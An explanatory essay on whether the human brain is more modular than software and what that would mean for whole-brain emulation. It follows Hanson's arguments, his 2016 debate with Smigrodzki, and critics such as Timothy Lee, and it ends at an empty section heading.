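# Is the human brain more modular than software, and what would that mean for whole-brain emulation?

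## What the dispute is about

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a mind into a computer. A laboratory would scan a particular brain, recording its cells and their connections, and use the scan to build a computer model that behaves as that brain would. Nobody has done this for a human being. The best-known account of what might follow if somebody did is *The Age of Em* (2016) by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. The book describes an economy in which working emulations of people, which Hanson calls "ems", have become cheap enough to displace humans from almost all jobs.

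In the year the book came out, Hanson argued on a mailing list with Rafal Smigrodzki, who had spent several years looking for the genes that wire part of the brain. Smigrodzki said that human brains are modular and rest on a small number of principles. Hanson replied that nobody knows whether either claim is true. Much of what one can expect of ems depends on who was right. Engineers might be able to trim and repair a mind made of separable parts, but do little more than copy one whose parts are closely intertwined. "Modular" can refer to at least three different properties, and a system can have one without the others.

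### Emulation and the three technologies it needs

The term "emulation" comes from computing. Suppose a firm wants to keep using an old program on a new machine. Its programmers can reverse engineer the program, which means working out what each part does and how, then writing a new program from that understanding. Or they can port it by writing an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one, and running the old program on it unchanged. Porting doesn't require anyone to understand the program. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the science journalist John Horgan asked Hanson for a short version of his book, and Hanson described an em as a port in which a specific human brain takes the place of the old program.

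Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) define the idea more exactly in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop Hanson attended. A system in state *x(t)* with inputs *I* moves to its next state by a rule, *x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))*, and its output is *O(t) = g(x(t))*. A second system, with its own rule *F*, simulates the first if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and produces the same output within some tolerance. It emulates the first if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states. An emulation therefore has to reproduce the first system's internal chain of causes, which a simulation need not do.

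No brain model could meet that definition strictly. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two copies that start out very slightly different will drift apart. They suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An em that met this standard would behave as the original person might have behaved, but not necessarily as that person actually would have.

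The model mostly has to reproduce the signals that brain cells called neurons send one another. A neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends them out along another fibre, the axon. Each signal is an electrical pulse, or spike, of about a tenth of a volt that lasts about a millisecond. Chemicals called neurotransmitters carry the signal across the synapse, a small gap between one neuron's axon and the next neuron's dendrite. Synapses form, strengthen, weaken and dissolve throughout life, and these changes are a large part of how a brain stores what it learns. Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, also by Horgan, puts the number of neurons at about 100 billion (an old round figure; later counts are somewhat lower) and says a single neuron can connect to as many as 100,000 others.

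A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. It does not describe how each neuron behaves electrically. Biologists published the connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. More than twenty years later, Sandberg and Bostrom noted that detailed electrical measurements of those neurons were still missing.

Hanson told Horgan that ems require three technologies, none of which is good enough yet but all of which probably will be within roughly a century. One is scanning with enough spatial and chemical resolution to capture what matters in each cell. The consensus at the Oxford workshop was that this meant resolving blocks of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, since the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across. Another is a set of cell models, one for every kind of cell in the brain. Each model is a mathematical rule that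 gives a cell's output signals and changes of state from its inputs. Many models would be needed, since researchers have found scores of distinct types of neuron in the visual system alone.

The remaining requirement is fast, cheap computers, and how fast they must be depends on how much detail the cell models contain. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. Most workshop participants placed the necessary level between the fourth, where a model tracks spikes and the state of synapses, and the sixth, where it also tracks the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. Two thought that the first emulations might have to go further down, to the states of protein complexes. This is weak evidence, because it comes from an informal poll of interested experts at a time when nobody had emulated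 anything with a brain.

### Three meanings of "modular"

Both sides of the 2016 argument drew comparisons with software. Programmers write source code, which people can read and which includes names for its parts and often comments explaining them. Another program translates this into object code, the machine instructions that the computer runs, and most of the names and comments are lost. Someone who has only the object code can copy and run it but will struggle to see what each part is for. One part of a program depends on another if it uses the other's results or assumes something about how the other works, so a change in one place can cause a failure elsewhere. Programmers call code "spaghetti" when these dependencies run in all directions.

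*Modularity of parts* is the degree to which a system divides into parts that depend little on one another, so that changing or removing one part doesn't disrupt the rest. A desk lamp has some modularity of parts because its bulb can be replaced without changing the rest of the lamp. A word processor does too if the user can replace its spelling checker with another company's without affecting the other features.

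*Separation of levels* is the degree to which one can predict the behaviour of a higher level while ignoring most detail of the level below. In a brain, the higher level is cells sending signals and the lower level is molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom call this "scale separation". One of their examples is the computer, where an engineer can predict every logical operation on a chip without following the electric currents that carry it out. Their counterexample is turbulence, where nobody can predict the large movements of the fluid without also simulating the small ones. They consider it an open question whether brains are more like the chip or the fluid, and they accept that emulation is infeasible if there is no suitable level below which detail can be ignored.

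The *number of mechanisms* is how many distinct rules or designs someone must know to build or explain the system. People who say the brain rests on "few principles" mean that this number is small. The rules of chess fit on a page or two, while a program that calculates income tax needs a separate rule for nearly every provision of the law. Even a system with few principles may need a lot of implementation detail, meaning whatever the principles don't specify but the system needs to work. A chess program contains the rules of chess and also thousands of lines that draw the board, run the clock and save the game.

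A system can have one of these properties without the others. A badly written payroll program on an ordinary computer has well-separated levels, since nobody who runs it has to think about electric currents, but its parts may be thoroughly entangled. A careful programmer could write the tax program as thousands of independent routines, which would make it very modular without reducing the number of rules. A few equations describe turbulent water, but it has no removable parts and no level at which the small-scale detail stops mattering. If the water is divided between two sealed tanks, each tank becomes an excellent module, since it can be removed without affecting the other, but the flow inside it is still just as hard to predict.

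A firm can copy the payroll program exactly and still be unable to alter it safely. Copying a system depends mainly on the separation of levels, editing the copy depends on the modularity of its parts, and building an equivalent from scratch depends on the number of mechanisms. A more modular system is therefore not necessarily easier to emulate.

People who debate emulation conflate these meanings. One commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, wrote that evolved systems have modularity "and hence abstraction layers", and cited the body's organs as proof. Another objected that organs are abstractions only in the way that a book's pages are, which doesn't help someone who wants to emulate the body. The objection seems correct, because we can't determine whether a liver cell can be modeled without its molecules from the fact that the liver is distinct from the lungs.

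Hanson makes a more careful claim in *Reply to Jones on Ems*, on Overcoming Bias. He distinguishes three features of biological systems: they divide into modules with distinct functions, they use one general-purpose design for many jobs (one main type of muscle, for instance), and only a few of the physical variables in each cell matter to the larger system. He says evolution produced some of each. His dispute with Smigrodzki was therefore about how modular brains are compared with software, and he could accept that they have modules.

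### The exchange of 2016

The two men argued on extropy-chat, a discussion list with roots in the transhumanist movement, first in March and again in June. The March thread began with a blog article by Horgan, most likely the one on the neural code, in which he wrote that nobody will upload a mind before neuroscientists learn how spikes become perceptions and memories. On 24 March Hanson remarked that even 100 megabytes of code can hold a lot of complexity, and that understanding it could take a very long time if it is tangled object code rather than documented source code.

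Smigrodzki (2016), in *sciam blog article*, replied two days later that some parts of the brain are modular and others are not. He granted that the midbrain and the structures below it are "non-modular, spaghetti-like" and that genes fix their wiring in detail. But he considered the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, highly modular, along with parts of the basal ganglia beneath it, and he thought these regions probably all run on one fairly uniform algorithm. He saw the lack of any method for scanning a whole brain synapse by synapse as the main obstacle to uploading. Once such a method existed, he thought the rest should be "relatively smooth sailing", although he conceded that abstracting the structure of a mind from the physical structure of its brain would take real work.

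Hanson did not dispute that some parts of the brain may be simple, or that they may fill most of its volume, but he answered that the small remainder could still take a long time to replace. He linked to his own Overcoming Bias post, *How Good 99% Brains?*, which makes the same case at more length. On 29 March Smigrodzki accepted the post's premises but rejected its conclusion, arguing that the genetically complex parts of the brain have little to do with intelligence. He expected general artificial intelligence long before anyone uploads a mouse, whereas Hanson's post had been pessimistic about human-level AI arriving before emulation. Both men thought some of the brain was complex, and in March they disagreed about how much that part matters.

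The June exchange was narrower. *The Age of Em* was out, and the two were now discussing whether engineers could produce a generic em, an emulation stripped of one person's memories and habits so that others could train it afresh. Hanson compared this to extracting a "generic" financial system from dozens of decades-old financial programs that do similar jobs, with only their object code to work from. He thought this would be very hard, and that extracting a generic mind from scanned brains would be hard for the same reason.

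Smigrodzki replied that the analogy fails because existing programs vary widely in language and structure, whereas ems would differ only slightly from one another. He wrote that human brains are modular, while object code is not obviously so. Whole scientific disciplines study the brain, he argued, and by the time anyone can build ems, researchers will know far more about it than they do today. He also held that brains organise themselves from a few basic principles, so anyone who knows those principles can build a generic em. Such an em could keep its most important memories and "flush away cruft".

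In his answer of 23 June, Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, named three things that Smigrodzki did not know:

1. that human brains are any more modular than typical software;
2. that a brain embodies only a small number of principles, without masses of implementation detail that it also needs in order to work;
3. that the many different parts of the brain are all written in the same "language".

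The remark about modularity concerns modularity of parts, and the one about principles concerns the number of mechanisms. On the most natural reading, the remark about language also concerns the number of mechanisms, because if the visual system and the brainstem represent and process information by different conventions, someone who has worked out one has to start again on the other.

None of the three affects the separation of levels, so none is an argument against emulation. Both men thought emulation possible in principle. They differed over what anyone could do with a scanned brain besides run it. A generic em is also different from the "species generic brain emulation" that Sandberg and Bostrom list among their success criteria, which is a copy good enough to behave and learn like a human being in general but not to be recognisable as a particular individual. Smigrodzki's generic em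 would be made by deliberate editing, which is a different and possibly much harder task than imperfect copying.

Hanson's three points are claims about ignorance, so they don't establish that brains are less modular than software. Yet in the same exchange he referred to "the spaghetti object code that is the human brain", which is a positive claim about how brains are built. His argument against Smigrodzki requires only doubt that brains are more modular than software. His own expectations about how ems would age and how far anyone could modify them rely on the stronger claim, which needs its own evidence.

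### Three positions and four points of fact

Hanson thinks the brain is a tangle, but that engineers can copy it without understanding it. He relies on a separation of levels, arguing in *Signal Mappers Decouple* (Overcoming Bias) that anything that evolved to process signals must keep those signals largely independent of its other physical detail. Smigrodzki thinks the brain, or at least the part that matters for intelligence, is modular and built on few principles, so engineers could take a scanned mind apart as well as run it.

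Unlike either man, the sceptics deny that a scan plus simple cell models would yield a working copy at all. The writer Timothy Lee, in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, sees no reason to think anyone will ever turn a scanned brain into functionally equivalent software. The physicist Richard Jones argues in Soft Machines' *Your mind will not be uploaded* that a simulation would have to work at the scale of molecules, not cells. On this view, details that are still unknown matter, and copying a brain requires much of the understanding that Hanson hopes to do without.

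The positions differ on four questions of fact. The first is whether the brain's wiring is more modular than software's dependencies when researchers measure both the same way, which bears directly on the first of Hanson's doubts. The second is whether surgeons, engineers and experimenters can remove, replace or study parts of the brain separately. Smigrodzki's hopes for editing ems depend on this. The third is how many separate mechanisms a brain contains, since a large number would count against the generic em but not against copying individuals. The fourth is whether models built from a wiring diagram and simple cell rules behave like the animal that supplied the wiring. Here Hanson and Smigrodzki are on the same side against the sceptics, because neither could get an em by the route he had in mind if such models failed for lack of molecular detail.

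## Hanson's view: a tangled brain that can be copied without being understood

More than twenty years before *The Age of Em*, Hanson argued that a brain could be copied without being understood. His explanation of why brains are tangled came later and starts from the fact that brain tissue requires a lot of resources.

### Moving a program without understanding it

Hanson (1994) was pessimistic about artificial intelligence in *If Uploads Come First*, an article for the magazine *Extropy*. After nine years of research in the field, he had the impression that designing an intelligent system from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks engineers would ever face. Computers as powerful as a brain could therefore arrive well before anyone knew how to program them to think, and he asked what people might do with them in the meantime.

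Hanson's answer was that researchers could copy the software already in people's heads. Without understanding the brain's larger organisation, they could learn to identify small units within it, perhaps synapses, whole cells or clusters of cells, each with a limited set of internal states and a limited number of ways to interact with its neighbours. They would then find a "good enough" model of how each unit's state changes with its interactions. Finally, they would take a real brain apart, record every unit, its state and its connections, and run all the models together on a computer. Hanson argued that the whole would respond to inputs with the same sort of outputs as the original, even if it didn't reproduce every detail. He called the result an "upload", and later an "em".

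Hanson compared copying a brain to porting software, which requires the programmer to understand the program's language. Someone who knows what every instruction in an old program does can convert it line by line without knowing whether it calculates pensions or plays chess. Similarly, an engineer who knows what each cell does with its inputs could convert a brain without knowing where it stores the memory of a face.

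The comparison only helps if good models of the small units exist. Hanson gave two reasons to think they do. Ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, so a small piece of tissue has a limited number of relevant states and only its surroundings affect it directly. Brain states are also stable against small disturbances. He admitted that the models might be hard to find. In a footnote, he called it extremely unlikely that non-local effects of quantum gravity play an important role in the brain, as the physicist Roger Penrose had suggested.

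Locality implies that some model exists but not that the model is simple enough to use, since locality holds equally for a cubic millimetre of storm cloud. Hanson's argument therefore depends mostly on stability. There is reason for caution about that too, because he already accepted in the same 1994 article that a nearly correct copy could be useless. He expected some early attempts to be near misses, models that fail on "important details like hormonal regulation of emotions", and he thought these would probably go mad or attempt suicide.

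### The argument from signals

By 2011 Hanson had a better reason to expect usable cell models. It comes from the engineering of signal processors, which are devices that turn particular inputs into particular outputs, as a telephone or a hearing aid does. He set it out on Overcoming Bias and restated it in *The Age of Em*, in a passage that the AI researcher Steven Byrnes quotes at length in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. The argument runs as follows:

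1. A signal processor maintains some intended relation between its inputs and its outputs. It is also a physical object, and it can vary in vastly more ways than that relation involves. A telephone's casing warms up and its circuit board flexes, for instance.
2. If these extra variables affected the signals much, the outputs would wander. A working signal processor must therefore keep the variables that carry signals largely isolated from all the others.
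3. Natural selection shaped brains over millions of years to process signals, so brains must have this isolation too.
4. A model that reproduces what a brain does therefore needs only the variables that carry signals, and the rules by which each part turns its inputs into outputs. These variables are a tiny fraction of everything physically going on in the brain.
5. The signal processing of a brain is the sum of the signal processing of its cells. A decent model of each type of cell, together with a scan that shows the state of each cell and its connections, is therefore enough.

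Hanson allows one exception to this separation of levels. Some devices use random noise, which they get by coupling to almost any physical variable that fluctuates, but he considers this rare. He doesn't claim to know how many signal variables a brain has, but he is confident that it has far fewer of them than physical variables. He accepts that more signal variables would make emulation harder.

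*The Age of Em* adds that most of the brain's signals seem to be spikes, which are especially easy to identify and especially independent of other physical variables. If progress continues at the pace of the last few centuries, Hanson expects that researchers will need at most a thousand years to understand in detail how individual cells encode and transmit signals.

Byrnes, who doubts that this will work, describes how an em of Hanson's kind would look to a programmer. It would be an enormous list, in which each entry gives a numbered neuron, its properties, and the type of synapse connecting it to another numbered neuron. An emulation built by reverse engineering would look more like a complicated machine-learning program, with readable names such as "value function" and one person's memories loaded as data.

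Hanson's main evidence is the artificial ear. In 2011 he said 200,000 people were using one, evidently meaning cochlear implants, which pick up sound with a microphone and stimulate the auditory nerve electrically. Their designers did not have to simulate the ear's fluid, bone and membranes the way forecasters simulate the atmosphere. Hanson expected that someone with one artificial and one natural ear could tell them apart, but he thought the artificial one was good enough for most practical purposes.

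He also pointed out that people still think almost as well as usual after a blow to the side of the head, or with various odd chemicals in their blood. They can do most of what most jobs require even on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters.

The drug example also shows that Hanson sets a low standard for a copy. His main claim is that ems could replace people in the vast majority of the economy, and he says the equivalent of human brains on mild drugs would be plenty for that. In 1994 he suggested that uploads with crude artificial eyes and fingers could start out in trades such as writing novels or doing mathematics.

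The economist Bryan Caplan accused Hanson of taking a metaphor literally. Caplan thought Hanson had reasoned that because the mind is like a computer, and people can move a computer's data to another computer, people could do the same with a mind. Hanson replied that he meant it literally, because according to the standard theory, the function of minds is to process signals, and brains are the physical devices that do it. A critic could reject that theory, reject the standard account of how physical devices process signals, or accept both and say that the brain is too complex for anyone to replicate soon. Hanson's position is stronger, because his argument depends on what natural selection favoured in brains and would work just as well if nobody had ever compared a brain to a computer.

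### The exchange with Timothy Lee

Lee's objection was more serious. After hearing Hanson on EconTalk, an economics podcast hosted by Russ Roberts, he published a post on 13 January 2011 rejecting the whole idea. He first distinguished porting from emulation. Porting a program, as he used the word, means modifying it for a new platform, which takes some understanding of the program. Hanson had emulation in mind. The next day the blogger hony (2011), in *A Failed Take-Down of Robin Hanson*, complained that Lee was merely arguing semantics. But Lee drew the distinction to ask why emulation works so well on computers.

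Lee answered that people design computers from a specification that states which details of the machine's operation matter. Someone who writes an emulator for an old games console implements the mathematical model in that specification and ignores the electric currents, and the emulator can behave exactly like the console for as long as it runs. The brain has no specification, so anyone who models it has to guess which details matter and will inevitably leave out some that do. Lee compared this to weather forecasting, where small errors grow until long-range forecasts become worthless. He expected small errors in models of neurons to grow in the same way, and he saw no reason to think that a neuron, itself a complex biological system, would ever reduce to a manageable model.

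Hanson replied with the signal argument. No human designed the brain, but selection put enormous pressure on it to perform particular functions. Weather has no function, so nothing has favoured storms whose large movements are independent of their small ones.

This seems a good answer to the comparison as Lee first made it. A reader who commented on Lee's post pointed out another problem with the comparison. He agreed that a simulated brain would drift away from the original, but he didn't much care whether his copy chose cornflakes or porridge three months later. A weather model that is wrong about next month's rain can still produce realistic weather. Drift would ruin the emulation only if it carried the simulated brain into states that no healthy brain enters, as with the mad uploads in Hanson's 1994 article.

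In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, Lee conceded that readers had largely good reasons for disliking the weather example, and tried again. He said Hanson had changed his claim. On the podcast, Hanson had said engineers could scan a brain and port it without understanding it, but now he said they had to identify its key signals and how each part transforms them, which sounded to Lee like understanding. He thought artificial ears were an especially poor example. Engineers had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electrical signals, and they made an artificial ear by working out what an ear is for and building a quite different device to do the same job. Nobody scanned an ear and copied it. Nobody has a comparable account of what a replacement for the brain would need to do.

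Lee's new example was the protein, a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists knew the sequences of many proteins and understood the chemistry fairly well, but Lee wrote that the most powerful computers were still unlikely to predict the folded shape of an arbitrary sequence "within our lifetimes". Computer scientists believe that the general problem is NP-hard, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that stays fast on the hardest cases as the chains get longer. Lee argued that one can know every component of a system and every rule for how they interact, and still have no efficient way to compute what the system will do. He thought brains probably have some features that are hard to compute, because selection does not depend on whether a brain is easy to compute.

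That evening Hanson added a short answer to his post, saying that protein folding, like the weather, is not a signal processor. The only understanding he required was a decent signal-processing model of each type of cell. He said that good models of some types already existed and that researchers just needed to build them for the rest.

Hanson was right that he hadn't changed his claim. His 1994 article had already called for models of small units, and had claimed only that the levels above them needn't be understood. In 2016 he told Horgan much the same thing, that creating an em requires understanding how each cell type processes signals but not why that works at higher levels of organisation.

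Lee had the better argument about ears, however. Artificial ears support Hanson's claim about levels, because they do an organ's job while leaving out nearly all of the organ's physical detail. But nobody made them by modelling the ear cell by cell, so they aren't evidence that engineers can find the right details that way. They also work partly because the user's healthy brain learns to interpret their unfamiliar signals, and an em would have no such brain to help it.

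Later progress has undermined Lee's protein example. In the 2020 round of CASP, the field's regular blind test, Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratory measurements. Lee had expected this to take longer than a lifetime, but it took less than ten years. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. When Lee's post appeared, one reader pointed out that NP-hardness describes the hardest cases and doesn't show that typical ones are hard, which Lee accepted as an important caveat. Another added that nature almost certainly doesn't solve the hardest cases either.

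Yet DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the very large collection of protein structures that biologists had already measured, and AlphaFold also compares related sequences from different species. It does not follow the atoms as they move. Lee's underlying point is therefore stronger than his example, because knowing the components and the rules had not been enough without a great deal of data about finished proteins. The equivalent for a brain would be to train a model on recordings of what brains do, which is a different project from the one Hanson describes.

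The worry about NP-hardness was probably misplaced. The reader who commented on how nature folds proteins also noted that, unless quantum effects matter, the time needed to simulate a biological process grows roughly in proportion to its number of atoms, so the difficulty is the very large number of atoms rather than explosive growth in simulation time. Whether a brain would take too much computation to simulate then depends on how many of those atoms a model can ignore, and that depends on whether brains actually keep their signals isolated.

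### How much of the signal argument holds

Hanson wrote that a signal processor "simply must" minimise the coupling between its signals and everything else, but there is at least one clear counterexample. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a computer version of natural selection to configure a chip whose internal connections a user can rearrange. The circuit had to tell two tones apart, which is one of the simplest signal-processing tasks. Thompson tested each candidate circuit on a real chip and used the better performers to produce the next generation.

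The winning circuit did this very efficiently, but its design was strange. Some of the cells in its ten-by-ten grid had no path of connections to the working part of the circuit, but fixing them at a constant value made the circuit perform worse. They presumably influenced it through physical side effects that don't appear on a wiring diagram, so copying only the diagram would have left out something the circuit needed.

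Hanson could reply that the experiment didn't reward circuits for coping with very different conditions. Brains have to work in fever and in cold, from infancy to old age, and in bodies that differ. A brain that depended on delicate physical side effects would often fail, so selection should favour isolation. This is a good reason to expect a strong tendency towards isolation in brains, but it doesn't prove Hanson's claim that isolation "must" occur.

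A reader of Hanson's reply to Caplan argued that the brain is unlikely to be a pure signal processor, because it also does other things, has to fit inside a skull, and evolved through a process that can reach only designs close to existing ones. The reader added that some of the impurities may be essential to how the brain processes signals.

The evidence from blows to the head is weaker than it looks. It shows that people can tolerate a disturbance to many physical variables, but not that a model can leave those variables out. If cells actively hold their internal chemistry steady, a person may recover well from a knock because of mechanisms that a simple model would omit.

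Drugs are a different case, because neurotransmitters are part of the signal. People can work on moderate doses, which suggests that a model could get some of its signal variables moderately wrong and still be useful. This supports Hanson's low bar for usefulness more than it supports isolation. He also picked chemicals that leave people able to work, which general anaesthetics do not.

Even if brains do isolate their signals, researchers still have to find out which variables carry them, and a tiny fraction of the brain's physical variables could still be an enormous number. An essay in The New Atlantis argues that whole-brain emulation will be possible only when researchers can answer questions such as which physical properties of the brain's basic functional unit a simulation can leave out. Hanson gives a reason to believe that this question has an answer, but he doesn't say what the answer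 is.

The weakest step in Hanson's argument is the one from brains to cells. Selection favours animals that behave reliably, wherever in the brain that reliability comes from. The variables that carry signals might include the states of individual proteins inside a synapse. In that case, models that track only spikes and connections would fail, even though the isolation would be real and Hanson could be right about signal processors in general. Ruling this out takes experiments, such as attempts to reproduce the behaviour of worms, flies and mice from their wiring, because arguments about design can't do it.

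Hanson's low bar helps him with Lee's complaint that simulations of natural systems are never more than approximately right, which doesn't matter if ems only have to be useful workers. But the kind of error matters a good deal. Hanson assumes that the errors in a decent set of cell models would add up to something like mild intoxication, though for all anyone knows they might add up to something like psychosis. Accepting the low bar also means giving up part of what attracts many people to the idea. A copy that works well but has a noticeably different personality might satisfy an employer, but it would disappoint someone who hoped to survive as an em.

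### Why scarce tissue might produce a tangle

None of this bears on whether a brain divides neatly into parts. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, Hanson argues that brains divide less neatly than software. In the post he calls *The Age of Em* his first book, so he probably wrote it after the book came out in 2016. He uses "code" for both the programs people write and the brain structures that do similar work.

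Hanson describes two ways to keep code manageable. One is abstraction, replacing many similar systems with a few more general ones. This saves space, and each improvement has to be made only once. The other is modularity of parts, which he and Smigrodzki argued about in 2016.

Programmers have plenty of computer memory, and when they can't find existing code that nearly does the job, they write new code. They avoid tying it closely to other code, and they don't spend long looking for the best way to organise it, because somebody will probably rewrite it soon. In Hanson's view, this produces code that is highly modular but not very well organised.

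Brains never had the equivalent of a programmer's blank screen, because neural tissue takes up scarce space and uses a lot of energy. Brains don't separate hardware from software, so a limit on tissue is also a limit on code. A brain could gain new abilities only by growing more tissue, deleting something old, or finding a more compact way to do what it already did. Hanson argues that over millions of years this favoured brains that reused and combined what they had, which left them better organised and integrated than software, but less modular.

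A small sailing boat is a bit like this. The table folds down into a bunk and the steps double as the engine cover, so taking out almost anything means losing something else. In a large house these things would be separate, and the owner could replace the dining table without thinking about where people sleep.

Hanson thinks his account explains why brains do well at broad, general tasks, why it is hard to break off a small piece of one and use it on a small problem, and why their older evolved systems show little sign of the decay that afflicts ageing software. He also says that brains withstand local damage better than software does, and suggests this may be partly because they have more redundancy. This is in tension with his theory that scarcity forced redundancy out. Perhaps he means that a brain has many similar neurons contributing to each job but few duplicate designs. That would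 be consistent with his theory, but he doesn't say so.

This view is also in some tension with Hanson's 1994 claim that evolution had mostly left the brain's old, complex systems alone and added new functions by wrapping them in "new add-on modules". That is closer to how he now describes programmers, who write something new and connect it to the old code where convenient. Evolution could have both added modules and reworked old systems, at different times or in different regions. But his scarcity argument predicts a tangle only where selection reworked old systems, and he gives no evidence of how often it did.

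Hanson proposes a test that uses software instead of brains. Evolution wrote the code in brains, brains write ordinary programs, and some of those programs write other programs. He calls this third level of code "code-cubed". A person brings a large, well-integrated mind to each piece of code, which gives the code some coherence. A program that writes code has no such mind, works very fast and has plenty of empty memory. Hanson therefore predicts that code-cubed is even more modular than code written by people, less well organised and quicker to decay. He thought the data to check this should already exist, but he hadn't found them.

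One of Hanson's readers wrote in support that programmers often use a tool to generate code from the description of a database, and that when the description changes, they run the tool again and hardly ever edit the old output by hand. Hanson welcomed this as expert confirmation, but it is weak confirmation, because rerunning a tool takes so little effort that people would do it however modular the output was. A proper test of the prediction would compare the number of dependencies in generated code and in similar code written by hand. A positive result would support the general idea that plentiful space leads to modular code, but it would not measure how modular the brain is.

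The test also seems hard to reconcile with Hanson's favourite analogy. His example of code-cubed is the output of a compiler, the program that translates source code into object code, and he predicts that such output is especially modular. Yet when he argued with Smigrodzki, he compared a tangled brain to "spaghetti object code". The analogy confuses being hard to read, which object code certainly is, with having many dependencies. Language models, which now write a good deal of software, complicate the test further. A trained neural network is in some ways closer to Hanson's description of a brain than to a program that somebody typed, so it isn't clear what his theory predicts about the code it produces.

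### How both claims can be true

Hanson defends emulation by saying that the brain keeps its signals separate from the rest of its physics. When he discusses editing ems, he also says that everything in the brain connects to everything else, by which he means that the signals are tangled with one another. These claims are compatible, though they can sound contradictory. On his view a brain is like the badly written payroll program, which a firm can copy exactly but can't safely alter.

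Hanson's use of the word "language" can be confusing for the same reason. In 1994 he said that porting a brain requires knowing the language it is written in, meaning the rules that small units such as cells follow. In the 2016 exchange he most likely meant the conventions by which different regions represent information. An engineer could know every rule that cells follow without knowing what any region represents. Knowing those rules would be enough to run an em, but not to combine pieces of two ems or remove a bad habit from one.

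The tangle even strengthens the case for copying whole brains. If engineers could extract the part of a brain that does contract law, they wouldn't need to scan and run the rest of the lawyer. Hanson thinks they can't, so he expects the first ems to be complete people, with the desires that come from what he called, in his interview with Horgan, the "spaghetti code that evolution gave humans".

The claims are therefore consistent, but Hanson's reasons for them are in tension. He expects tangled parts because selection had to get as much as possible out of scarce tissue. One way to do that is to use the same physical detail for several purposes, and the argument from scarcity isn't limited to large details. A molecule that helps keep a cell alive might also carry part of a signal. Thompson's circuit was highly efficient, and it seems to have used physical effects that a human engineer would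 have tried to shut out. If scarcity had the same result in brains, their levels would be tangled as well as their parts.

Hanson's two conclusions require that scarcity was strong enough to tangle the brain's parts and that the need for reliability was strong enough to keep stray physical detail out of the signals. This is plausible, because two tasks can share a circuit without making its signals noisier, whereas a signal that depends on the cell's housekeeping chemistry will be disturbed whenever that chemistry changes. But it is a guess about how two pressures balanced over millions of years, and the balance may have varied across the brain.

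## The opposing view: a modular brain built on few principles

Smigrodzki considered the cortex simple, unlike the tangled midbrain and the structures below it, because he believed that most of an adult cortex's enormous complexity comes from experience.

### A short rule and a long education

In March 2016 Smigrodzki suggested that it takes more genetic information to specify the lower brain than the cortex, even though the cortex is much larger and learns far more. He compared the cortex to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which had beaten one of the world's best players earlier that month. A description of AlphaGo's learning algorithm would be many times shorter than a description of the program after millions of games. Similarly, the genes might specify a fairly simple way of learning, and a person's cortex would be the result of decades of that learning.

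On this account, the lower brain holds evolved knowledge that an individual can hardly change. A baby doesn't have to learn to breathe, for instance. The cortex inherits much less, only enough to build what Smigrodzki called "an individual learning engine".

In June he used the same idea against Hanson's comparison of the brain to old financial software, which programmers had written explicitly and in great detail. He thought the brain's organising principles were orders of magnitude smaller than the memories and other structures they produce.

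Hanson replied that plenty of software learns from data too. If learning made so much difference, he said, Smigrodzki could imagine dozens of decades-old statistical programs instead of financial ones, and extracting a generic version from their object code would be just as hard.

This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to extract the principles from scans, but it is less effective if the learning rule is so short that researchers can discover it some other way. AlphaGo's designers could produce a new player by rerunning their training procedure, without looking inside the trained network. Removing a single bad habit from the trained network would have been much harder. The analogy therefore supports building a new mind from its principles, but it doesn't help much with simplifying a mind that has already learned. A generic em built from principles would also start out as something like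 an infant, and somebody would have to raise it.

### One circuit, many copies

The idea of a uniform cortical algorithm goes back to Vernon Mountcastle, a neurophysiologist at Johns Hopkins University. In the 1950s he recorded from the part of the cortex that handles touch. When he pushed an electrode straight down through its layers, the neurons at each depth responded to the same area of the body and the same kind of stimulus. When he moved the electrode sideways, it passed through blocks of similar neurons, typically 200 to 500 micrometres wide, and the responses changed abruptly from one block to the next. He concluded that the cortex consists of columns, with signals travelling mostly up and down within each one.

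Mountcastle turned this into a general principle in 1978 and restated it in *Dynamic Neuronal Operations within the Somatic Sensory Cortex* (1988). There he wrote that each major structure of the brain consists of many copies of a small circuit, which is similar throughout a structure but differs between structures. How a column processes its inputs depends on the general properties of the structure and on the column's outside connections. If the circuit is much the same everywhere in the cortex, a patch of visual cortex is visual mainly because it receives signals from the eyes.

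The entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins popularised the idea in his book *On Intelligence* (2004), where he took Mountcastle to mean that every region of the cortex performs a common algorithm. The web page *Vernon Mountcastle*, from Information Philosopher, objects that Mountcastle claimed only that columns have a similar processing function. Mountcastle's 1988 paper supports this more cautious reading. In it, he admitted that nobody could precisely define the operation of any small area of the cortex. He did not even know whether four neighbouring strips of the touch cortex process their inputs in qualitatively different ways.

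Mountcastle called his columns "modules" in the sense of repeated units, which need not be independent. The stones of an arch may be identical, yet removing one brings down the others. If his hypothesis is right, the cortex has fewer mechanisms, but not necessarily much modularity of parts. He also thought that columns in distant places form precisely connected "distributed systems", and he left open how far any one area performs a higher function by itself. Smigrodzki called the cortex both highly modular and uniform, but evidence for either property doesn't support the other.

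### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

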